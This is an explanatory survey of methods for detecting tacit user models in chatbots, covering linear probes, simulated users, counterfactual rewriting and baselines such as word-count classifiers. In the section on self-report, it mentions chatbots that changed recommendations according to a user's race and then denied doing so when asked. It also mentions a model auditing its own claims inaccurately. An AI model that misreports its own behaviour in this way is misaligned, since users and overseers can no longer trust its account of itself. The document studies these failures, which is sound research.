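# Detecting tacit user models in neural networks with probes and simulated users

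## What a tacit user model is and how it can be looked for

A neural network that interacts with people, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can infer or assume things about a user and act on them. These inferences and assumptions are its user model. The user model is tacit when it can affect the network's behaviour without appearing in anything the system writes. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The language model gives the rate against the euro without mentioning that it took the user to be French.

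Choi and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that an inference took place. First, other answers fit the same assumption. For example, a question about "the capital" gets the reply "Paris". Second, the answers change with the cue, so a user who had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo would get replies suited to someone in Japan. The euro rate alone would be much weaker evidence, because Belgians use euros too, and a network with no representation of the user might produce "euro" simply because the conversation was about Paris. A request such as where to renew a driving licence, which Choi and colleagues also use, gives stronger evidence because the answer has to reflect where the user lives as well as the topic.

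In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) use the example of a user asking what colour a football is. Someone who spells the word "color" probably speaks American English and expects the answer "brown", while someone who writes "colour" expects "black and white". They call inferring a user's background from such cues and adapting the answer to it "implicit personalization", a term now common in the literature.

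A neural network turns input into output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the outputs are useful. The intermediate results are called activations, and they are arranged in layers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta with 5,120 activations per layer for every fragment of text. Activations are unlabelled, so to find out whether they encode a user attribute such as nationality, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the activations.

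A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next output or action. A chatbot chooses a piece of text, a recommender system chooses a video or a product, and a game-playing agent chooses a move. A simulated user is a program that imitates a person to train or test a policy. Many simulated users are language models, but they can be much simpler. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) built its simulated users from sentence templates with a gap for a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait.

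Researchers often speak of a network's "beliefs" about its user, using the word in a weak sense. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it for inferences that help explain and predict what the network does.

### This user, and users in general

Some of a network's assumptions about a user would be the same for anyone. Choi and colleagues found that their two Llama 3.1 models, when they had no information about the user's country, tended to answer as if it were the United States. To avoid mistaking this kind of general assumption for an inference about an individual, the researchers accepted an example only if the cue raised the probability of the attribute by at least 0.01.

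A user model can consist mostly of assumptions that are the same for every user. Holmov and colleagues compressed the activations of three open models into a vector of 128 numbers that summarises the user. These vectors pointed in nearly the same direction across conversations, with an average cosine similarity between 0.89 and 0.92 (identical directions score 1). The researchers estimate that about a fifth of each vector is specific to the individual. The shared part describes a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though confidence was high only for the good intentions.

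Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, but the user it assumes by default is American in one and European in the other. Choi and colleagues measured the default from answers to isolated questions. Holmov and colleagues averaged over a corpus of conversations, and they suspect that the corpus shaped the result. A model's default user therefore depends partly on the measurement conditions.

In the opening example, a chatbot that a Brussels bank had set up to quote every rate in euros would have given the same answer to everybody. To distinguish it from a chatbot that has inferred something about this user, we have to compare its answers to this user and to the one who mentions Shibuya. But this comparison can detect an inference only if it moves the answer away from the default. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven chatbots to recommend universities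 and neighbourhoods to users who stated their race, hinted at it or gave no sign of it. Recommendations for White users mostly did not differ from those for users who gave no sign. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested five open models and found that cues associated with White users did not significantly shift film recommendations in any of them. The networks may still have inferred something about White users without changing their recommendations, because the default may already have fitted those users.

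A user model can also be wrong. The person who mentioned the Eiffel Tower may be a tourist from Ohio. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe a simulated user who tells Google's Gemma 2 9B that he is a man, then talks about clothing design and other hobbies stereotypically associated with women. The model ends up treating him as a woman. Such guesses persisted for several demographic groups even though the user had stated a different identity at the start.

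Networks also go well beyond their evidence when nothing contradicts them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about a fictional user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate language model judged every claim about the user and found that, depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent went beyond the evidence. On whether a claim went beyond the evidence, the judge agreed with a human annotator for 95 percent of a sample of 400 claims. Checking a detection method against the user's true attributes will therefore count some correct readings of the network as errors, so Choi and colleagues check their method against the revealed belief, the attribute that the network's answers presuppose.

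### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a chatbot "knows" its user is French may mean that a probe can decode the user's nationality from the activations, that the network uses this information, that the network can report it, or that the network could use it to manipulate the user. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the next.

A probe can decode information that the network does not use. A network that has processed the words "Eiffel Tower" carries traces of them in its activations whether or not anything later depends on them. A probe might read "French" from those traces while the chatbot goes on quoting every rate in pounds. Experiments on other kinds of information have found such gaps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials on which a language model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a probe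 on the last layer still recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. Swapping activations in the middle layers changed the model's answer, although probes found little there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain activations, but swapping those no longer changed the answer. A given probe's success or failure therefore doesn't establish whether the model uses the information.

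A user model is tacit in the strict sense when the chatbot uses it but does not report it. For example, the chatbot quotes the euro rate but says no when the user asks whether it assumed anything about where they live. Kantharuban and colleagues observed the equivalent with race, in chatbots that changed their recommendations with the user's race but denied this when asked. A chatbot could conceivably also do the reverse, naming France when asked but still quoting the rate in pounds.

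Manipulation requires much more than a user model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. A chatbot that quotes prices in euros to a French user, and readily explains why, has used its user model and reported it, but has only saved the user a question. To manipulate the user, it would need a way to use the fact that they are French as leverage, and the user would have to respond to that leverage.

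Findings conflict on how much knowing facts about a person helps to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about politics with 76,977 people in the UK. Giving the models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and in some conditions their age, gender and party, added 0.43 percentage points to the average change of opinion, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the models to pack the conversation with information added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to persuade. By contrast, a 2024 study by Matz and others found that messages fitted to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues compare the two results and suggest that differing definitions of personalisation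 explain part of the conflict.

Both results concern persuasion in general, using facts that the researchers gave the model. They do not establish an upper limit on what a system could do with a weakness it discovered itself. Manipulation also does not require a model of the individual user. Flattery works on many people, and a system that flatters everyone needs only a general assumption about them.

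### Why asking the system is not enough

Chen and colleagues decided against simply asking the chatbot what it assumes about its user, because language models are unreliable at describing how they arrived at an output and often give convincing but spurious explanations. A chatbot answers "did you assume I was French?" as it generates any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. Since that conversation already contains the euro answer, the chatbot can infer the assumption from it, as any reader could. A "yes" may therefore show only that the network can interpret a transcript.

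A refusal is even harder to interpret. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that all three of their models retained demographic information that the user had stated, yet some avoided repeating it when asked directly. The researchers had expected that safety training might make models decline such questions. In a test on real conversations, Choi and colleagues trained a second network to interpret the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, and it named the user's gender correctly 47 percent of the time. Asking Llama directly, in two different ways, gave the correct answer 26 and 6 percent of the time. Direct questions had worked much better on the smaller 8B model. Choi and colleagues infer that such questions may become less reliable as models grow more capable, but two models and one sensitive attribute are weak evidence for a trend.

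Even an indirect request can bias the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the preceding conversation.

Self-report is least reliable for comparing systems. Sun and colleagues had each of their twelve models audit its own claims about the user. Qwen3-8B faulted 13 percent of its claims, while the external judge faulted 48.7 percent, the highest rate among the twelve. Across the models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, meaning that models that faulted fewer of their own claims tended to have more faulted by the judge. This finding is exploratory because, with so few models, the confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The audit was somewhat informative within a single model, where it ranked unsupported claims above supported ones 58 to 83 percent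 of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### Testing from the inside and from the outside

Two kinds of test don't rely on the system's own account of its user model. One kind reads or edits the network's activations. Researchers read them by training a probe. They edit them by steering, which adds a direction that changes what the network treats as true of the user, or by ablation, which removes a direction. When Chen and colleagues steered their chatbot toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before the edit. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper from the same group, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports user models in several open chatbots.

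These tests require access to the network's internals, which is why Chen and colleagues chose an open model. A company that offers a chatbot only through a website or a programming interface normally gives its customers only text. The developer of such a chatbot can run the tests itself, but an outside assessor needs the developer's cooperation.

Tests from the outside vary the user and keep the task fixed. Jin and colleagues state the underlying idea formally. Let *B* be the user's background as the network infers it and *Y* the network's answer. The background has a causal effect on the answer if there are two backgrounds *b*₀ and *b*₁ for which

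P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₀)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₁)),

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the value instead of merely observing it. Nobody can set *B* directly in a network whose inside is out of reach, so Jin and colleagues intervene on it indirectly. They take a question written in the style of one background, rewrite it in the style of another while preserving its meaning, collect both answers, and repeat this for many questions. A statistical test then decides whether the paired answers differ by more than chance would produce.

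The method assumes that the rewriting changes only the apparent user. That is doubtful in the football example, because texts with the spelling "color" mostly concern the brown ball, and a network could have learned to link the spelling to the ball without representing a person. A difference in the network's output shows that the cue matters, but not whether it acts through a user model.

Tests of this kind work on any system that accepts input. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues changed the name, e-mail address and professional background that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, received about its user. Claude's stated confidence in its own behaviour and abilities fell slightly when the user appeared to be a prominent figure in AI. They repeated their main comparison on 24 models from six families, several of them closed. Simulated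 users extend the approach to long conversations and to training, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that such a test is only as good as the simulation's likeness to real people.

The two families of methods work best together. Yan and colleagues wrote pairs of conversations that matched in topic and differed only in whether they contained demographic cues, then measured how much the film recommendations and the models' activations differed between the two versions. Where the cues had a strong effect, larger internal differences were correlated with larger shifts in the recommendations, at up to 0.87. On three of the five models, they then removed the internal difference while the network was generating its answer, which in many cases reduced the shift. This intervention links the change in behaviour to something inside the network, but on a closed model only the developer could carry it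 out.

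## Training a probe to read user attributes from a chatbot

To train a probe, researchers need conversations whose users have known attributes. They run each conversation through the chatbot, record some of its activations and fit the probe to predict the attributes from them. Then they test the probe on conversations not used in training. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 with LLaMa2Chat-13B, and later researchers have reused much of their design, sometimes to correct it.

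### Attributes, categories and labels

Chen and colleagues chose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status because these attributes influence decisions such as hiring, lending and university admissions. They divided age into four categories (under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64), education and socioeconomic status into three each, and gender into two.

Other researchers have probed for less tangible attributes. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) used the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that describes impressions of people in terms of warmth and competence. Language models reported their impressions inconsistently when asked, but probes could decode them more consistently. *What gives you away*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replicated Chen and colleagues' probes on newer models and added one for mood. In the post's tests, the mood probe only partly distinguished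 the user's emotions from the emotional tone of the conversation.

Ideally, the training data would be real conversations with people whose attributes are known. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself write conversations between a chatbot and an imagined user. In a typical instruction, they told the model that the user was male and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." This gave them 13,900 conversations with an average of 7.5 turns.

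Each conversation is labelled with the category named in the instruction, whether or not the text fits it. To check the fit, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the category from the text. Its guess matched the label in 88 percent of conversations for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. Most disagreements about age were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. There is no figure for education because GPT-4 could not settle on a level unless the user stated it, and it confused middle school with high school.

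GPT-4 also checked whether the imagined users had attributes besides the assigned one. If the men in the dataset often bought luxury cars, for example, a gender probe might learn to detect wealth. GPT-4 found such extra attributes in at most 1.3 percent of the conversations for any attribute.

### Which activations to read

A chatbot processes text in fragments called tokens, and the activations for each token can reflect only the text up to that point. Researchers therefore usually read the activations for the last token, which can reflect the whole conversation.

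Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes, which differ only in where the text ends. For the reading probes, they appended the start of a chatbot message, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. At that point the network is about to name the attribute, so its activations should contain its prediction. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message, with nothing appended, where the network is about to answer the user. The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes worked better for steering.

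The appended sentence prompts the network to infer the user's attribute, which it might never have done otherwise, so a successful reading probe shows that LLaMa2Chat can make the inference when prompted. The control probe is closer to ordinary use, in which someone might ask for a recipe without anyone mentioning their gender. This makes it more relevant to an assessor looking for a tacit user model, despite its lower accuracy.

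A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads, so researchers normally train a separate probe on each layer and compare the results. In LLaMa2Chat, accuracy generally rose with depth. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, which is available from the first layer on. For other information, accuracy can peak in an early layer. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports probes for all 29 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, counting the input layer. The probes were most accurate at layer 5 for both the dialect of a message (98.8 percent) and the gender of the name signed to it (71.7 percent).

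### The classifier

Chen and colleagues used logistic classifiers, which have the form

*p*(*x*) = σ(⟨*x*, *θ*⟩), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *x* is the list of 5,120 activations from one conversation at the chosen token and layer, and *θ* is a list of 5,120 weights. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function σ converts this sum, which can be any number, into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability *p* that the user belongs to the category. Such a probe is called linear because it depends on the activations only through this weighted sum. It can find an attribute that the network encodes along a single direction, but may miss one encoded in a more complicated way.

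Each probe recognises one category. One of the age probes learns to tell adolescents from users of all other ages, another does the same for children, and so on, an arrangement known as one-versus-rest. Training a probe means finding the weights that minimise

−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ))] + λ‖*θ*‖²,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if conversation *i* belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct answer. The second part, known as L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ.

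The penalty is needed because the probe has so many weights. Chen and colleagues had only 1,920 training conversations for gender and 3,600 for education, their largest set. A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. High accuracy on the training conversations is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned to read the attribute, so it has to be tested on unseen conversations.

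The dataset originally had a third gender category, non-binary. Chen and colleagues removed it because of problems in both the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers, which conflated non-binary identity with sexual orientation. With only two categories left, the male and female probes learn the same task with the labels swapped, so logistic regression gives them probabilities that add up to 1. A user who scores low on one must score high on the other, which makes it doubtful that, as Chen and colleagues argue, having separate probes lets the system represent a user who is neither male nor female.

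### Interpreting a single reading

A probe's output is easier to interpret as log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). For a logistic probe, the log-odds equal the weighted sum ⟨*x*, *θ*⟩. A value of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and a positive value means the category is more likely than not.

*What gives you away* has a good example from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose gender probe reads most messages as male:

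| Message | Probability of male | Log-odds | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 | – |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.5 | +2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 0 | −2.75 |

One reader of the post was puzzled that a self-described mum could be classified as 50 percent male. "Mum of three" only brought the reading to even odds because it started so far on the male side. In log-odds, the "mum" and "dad" phrases had equally large effects in opposite directions. The probabilities alone suggest that the network learned almost nothing from "dad" (a rise of 0.056) and a lot from "mum" (a fall of 0.44), yet still failed to identify a mother as a woman.

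One commenter suggested that this male default might come from the probe rather than the network. The author replied that the probe had been trained on equal numbers of men and women, and that the model itself answered "male" 78 percent of the time when asked the gender of the person who wrote a neutral message. The probe gave "male" 85 percent of the time. The model's answers suggest that it has a default of its own. But balanced training data cannot rule out a bias in the probe, because every training conversation was supposed to reveal the user's gender. The probe was not trained to recognize neutral messages and had no category for them, so it had to label them male or female.

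In the replication, the probe also rated "My husband and I" as slightly more male (0.97) than "My wife and I" (0.95), although it rated "I have a husband" as female. After further tests, the author concluded that the models tend to attach the gender of anyone mentioned to the user. A probe for the user's gender can therefore be partly detecting gendered words.

### Testing on held-out conversations

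Chen and colleagues trained their probes on 80 percent of the conversations and tested them on the other 20 percent, with each category in the same proportion in both parts. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Attribute | Conversations | GPT-4's agreement with the labels | Reading probes | Control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4,000 | 88% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 2,400 | 93% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
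| Education | 4,500 | not reported | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Random guessing would score about 0.25 for age, 0.5 for gender and 0.33 for the other two attributes. Picking the best layer on the same conversations used for the final score inflates that score, but only slightly here, because the sampling error is only about one percentage point with 480 test conversations for gender. A stricter design would keep a third set of conversations for the final score.

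The probes also identified user attributes more accurately than the chatbot's own answers did. When Chen and colleagues made LLaMa2Chat complete a similar sentence about the user, it was correct about gender in 86 percent of conversations, but about age in only 60 percent and education in 45 percent. The probes' accuracy levelled off at roughly 300 to 500 training conversations per category, so repeating the method on another model takes little data.

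The reading probes matched the age labels 98 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for GPT-4. They also reached 96 percent on education, which GPT-4 often could not determine. The probes may have done better because they had thousands of examples from which to learn how GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write a "child" or a "high school" user, while GPT-4 had to judge the text as an ordinary reader would. The same two models generated the test conversations from the same instructions, so these writing patterns would have helped there too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later found that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations did almost as well as the probes.

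### Stated and implied cues

Chen and colleagues' instructions mostly didn't specify whether the imagined users should state their attribute or only hint at it. Neplenbroek and colleagues objected in 2025 that the conversations mostly convey the attribute through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. Suppose GPT-3.5 makes its imagined women talk about skincare. A probe trained on those conversations can itself learn to associate skincare with women. If a real user later mentions skincare and the probe classifies them as female, researchers can't tell whether the stereotype comes from the chatbot or from the probe's training data.

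Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore trained their probes on explicit statements of user attributes and tested them on hints. The training texts were short introductions such as "Hi, I'm a woman", followed by Chen and colleagues' unfinished sentence. Each attribute (age, gender, race and socioeconomic status) had between 442 and 1,282 of these texts. A non-binary category caused no difficulty here, since the user stated it. The researchers also added a "no information" category for introductions like "Hello, how are you?", so the probe did not have to assign every user to a group.

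In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the probes reached 100 percent accuracy within the first half of the layers in all three models. This was expected because the introductions contain the answer. In the main test, the simulated users revealed nothing about themselves and then talked for six rounds about either neutral topics, such as bread, or topics stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup. The table shows how often the probe assigned the user to the stereotyped group by the end, with the figure for neutral conversations in brackets.

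| Stereotyped group | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98.8% (7.4%) | 24.6% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Hispanic | 89.0% (0%) | 53.8% (0%) | 5.4% (0%) |
| Female | 92.6% (35.6%) | 20.0% (0.1%) | 0% (0%) |
| Male | 71.9% (60.6%) | 10.9% (0.3%) | 10.5% (1.5%) |

The introductions did not mention miso soup, so the probes cannot have learned from them to associate it with Asian users. For Gemma and Llama, that association must come from the network.

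A probe trained on one-line introductions may not work on long conversations. After six neutral rounds, the age probe should have output "no information", but it classified the user as a child in nearly all conversations with Gemma and 90 percent of those with Llama. The figures for OLMo are suspect for the same reason. When users stated their gender at the start, the probe's accuracy fell from 100 to 44 percent over six neutral rounds. Yet the gender OLMo predicted as the most likely next word after the unfinished sentence was still the stated one in 90 percent of cases. OLMo had evidently retained the information, so the zeros in its column may reflect a failing probe more than an absence of stereotypes in the model.

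Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, also trained probes on statements. In each of their 2,500 training prompts, the user stated a gender, race and class and also mentioned somebody different, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". To predict the labels, a probe had to distinguish the user from the other person, which addressed the problem of users mentioning a husband or wife.

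They then applied the probes to users who mentioned only their occupation. In the three larger models they tested, the more women work in an occupation in the United States, the more strongly the probe classified the user as female, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. The readings of social class followed wages less closely, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. These probes, too, had little opportunity to learn such patterns from their training data. The networks might still only associate the word "nurse" with women in general, without modelling this particular user. The neighbours in the training prompts make this less likely but do not rule it out.

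### Role-played and real users

All the tests so far used invented users. Chen and colleagues also tried their gender probes on Reddit comments by 3,044 people whose gender was known, giving the chatbot five comments from each. Without further training, the reading probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for men and for women) of 0.85, and the control probe reached 0.70. The researchers suspect that the control probe did worse because nothing in the role-played conversations resembled this kind of request. That would be a drawback, because the control probe is the one that reads the network in ordinary use.

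Nineteen volunteers then talked to LLaMa2Chat while the reading probes estimated their attributes. After six turns, the probes correctly identified age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent). After one woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, the probes classified her as a man with little schooling. The group was small and unusual, since nine of the nineteen had doctorates, but accuracy was much lower than the 94 to 98 percent on role-played users.

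The results are weaker still when both the training and the test conversations come from real people. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 English conversations from two collections whose participants had reported their own demographics. They trained probes on the last token in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and scored the probes by macro F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms and weights every category equally. The probes generally beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but the best scores were only around 40 out of 100 with all categories and around 70 with two balanced ones, where guessing gets about 50. The probes predicted the user's proficiency in English better than any other attribute.

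Part of the difference may come from a stricter split between training and test data. Many participants had contributed several conversations, and the researchers put all of each person's conversations in the same set. Otherwise a probe could have matched people's favourite topics or phrases to their labels from the training data. Role-played data avoid this problem because no real person appears in several conversations, but the same two generators appear in all of them.

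Real conversations may also contain less information about the user, since real users haven't been instructed to make their gender evident. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave one of the two collections to Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, and asked it to identify each user's demographics. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

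## Checking that the probe reads more than the user's wording

A program that counts words can also predict a user's gender, for example from the word "dad" in "as a dad of three". The chatbot's activations contain information about that word too, so a probe that is no more accurate than the word counter may be detecting "dad", which would show only that the chatbot has processed the text.

A high score can also come from the probe itself. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, and a flexible probe can learn from them to infer the attribute from traces of the text. Its accuracy then reflects its own computation more than the chatbot's.

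### Activations cannot contain more information than the input

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data. Translating a letter may make it easier to understand, but it cannot add information about the writer.

A chatbot computes its activations from the input by fixed arithmetic, so the theorem applies to them. Let *T* be the user's attribute, *S* the input text and *R* the activations. The mutual information I(*T*; *R*) is the amount by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*. The theorem then gives

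I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, one could therefore reconstruct a sentence from its activations, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal. Almost any network that has processed a revealing conversation thus "contains information" about the user, and finding that information is not evidence that the network inferred anything.

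Pimentel and colleagues wondered whether probing makes sense. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied with the example of an encrypted document. It contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on how well a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can predict the attribute. Processing can increase usable information, so a chatbot that infers the user's gender may make that information easier for a probe to use.

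The theorem also allows a probe to outperform a word counter. A chatbot has learned from its training that miso soup is Japanese, but the phrase may never appear in the few thousand conversations used to train a word counter. The probe can benefit from the chatbot's general knowledge even though all the information about this user comes from the input.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could get the labels right only by memorising each word's label. They call the difference between a probe's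 accuracy on the part-of-speech task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but 21.6 points better at memorising random labels. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, such as those of Chen and colleagues, when the accuracies are similar. Pimentel and colleagues disagree and recommend the most accurate probe, however complex, because they want to estimate all the information in the activations.

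A control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, since some activations evidently make random labels easier to memorise than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with one that had random weights.

Control tasks are harder to design for user attributes than for properties of single words, because the same words recur in training and test data but whole conversations do not. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions. When trained on shuffled labels, the probe was 10.6 percent accurate, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. This check can reveal errors in the test procedure, but it hardly measures memorisation, because memorised labels don't help on new texts. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's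 task would assign a random label to each conversation topic and use the same topics in training and testing.

Even if a control shows that a linear probe cannot memorise random labels, the probe's accuracy may still come entirely from words like "dad" in the user's messages.

### Measuring what the activations add

Subtracting the accuracy of a classifier trained on the text from that of a probe trained on the activations can be misleading if the two are accurate for different users. Suppose a group has 50 men and 50 women, and 90 of them state their gender. A text classifier gets those 90 right and guesses correctly for half of the other ten, for an accuracy of 95 percent. If the activations reveal gender only for the ten users who did not state it, a probe gets those ten right and guesses correctly for half of the other 90, for an accuracy of 55 percent. The difference is −40 points, even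 though the activations reveal the gender of everyone who did not state it.

Hewitt and colleagues avoid this with conditional probing. They train one probe on a baseline *B*, and another on the baseline and the activations together:

gain = score(*B* and *R*) − score(*B*).

In the invented example, the combined probe can identify all 100 users, so the gain is 5 points. The comparison no longer penalizes the activations for lacking information that the text already supplies. Hewitt and colleagues used the network's input layer as their baseline, but for a user attribute, the baseline could be word counts from the conversation.

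### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 5 points means one thing if only 5 points were available and another if 50 were. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg therefore compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

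U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe at the floor has a U of 0, one at the ceiling has a U of 1, and one below the floor has a negative U. For a numerical target *T*, Garg defines the floor as

1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*),

where *O* stands for the simple inputs. This is the share of the variation in *T* that the simple inputs account for. Replacing *O* with the full input gives the ceiling, which no probe can exceed on average, by the data-processing inequality. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead.

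The ceiling matters because the data themselves can become less informative. In a controlled experiment, Garg found that a probe's score fell sharply on a new kind of data while its share of the headroom stayed about the same. With conditional probing alone, the network's representation would have seemed to deteriorate.

One can also use the combined score from conditional probing in the formula. With ideal predictors and unlimited data, this version of U is never lower than the ordinary one, so the ordinary U may understate what the activations add but cannot overstate it. With real data, both reference points are estimates. An undertrained text classifier sets the floor too low, which makes the probe look better. Garg recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at the probe's score and, where the choice is debatable, reporting several floors based on increasingly rich inputs.

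### The user-attribute probes compared with a text classifier

Garg applied this method to the probes of Chen and colleagues, using the role-played conversations they had released. To estimate the floor, he trained classifiers with no access to a language model on weighted counts of single words, pairs of words and sequences of two to four characters. A linear classifier did best for every attribute. Since nobody knows how accurately an ideal reader could identify these users, he set the ceiling to 1, the highest possible accuracy. If the true ceiling is lower, a positive U comes out too small.

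| Attribute | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U of the reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Counting words and characters alone reached an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98. Every reading probe's accuracy is within the 95 percent interval of this floor, and every control probe's accuracy is below the floor's central estimate.

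For gender, the rounded figures give

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

Garg reports 0.27, presumably because he used unrounded figures. Both numbers are very unstable estimates, so they are weak evidence that the probe recovered a quarter of what the wording left unexplained. U would be 0.45 if the true floor were 0.89, the lower end of its interval, and 0 if it were 0.94, the upper end. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores when the headroom is this small.

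The text classifier did about as well when it was given only the user's messages, with accuracies from 0.91 to 0.98. The cues it needs are therefore in what the role-played users write.

Garg also trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by LLaMa2Chat. Its score fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The released data contain no LLaMa2Chat conversations for education.) He concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversations. This is plausible for age and socioeconomic status, since classifiers trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. But for gender such a classifier reached only 0.77, almost the same as 0.76, so LLaMa2Chat may just have made its users' gender less obvious.

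Garg concludes that these accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" a user model inside the chatbot. They don't establish one because the text classifier does equally well without the chatbot, but a chatbot with a user model would have to base it on the same wording, so they don't rule one out either. The imagined users were supposed to reveal their attributes, so any competent method should score highly on these conversations.

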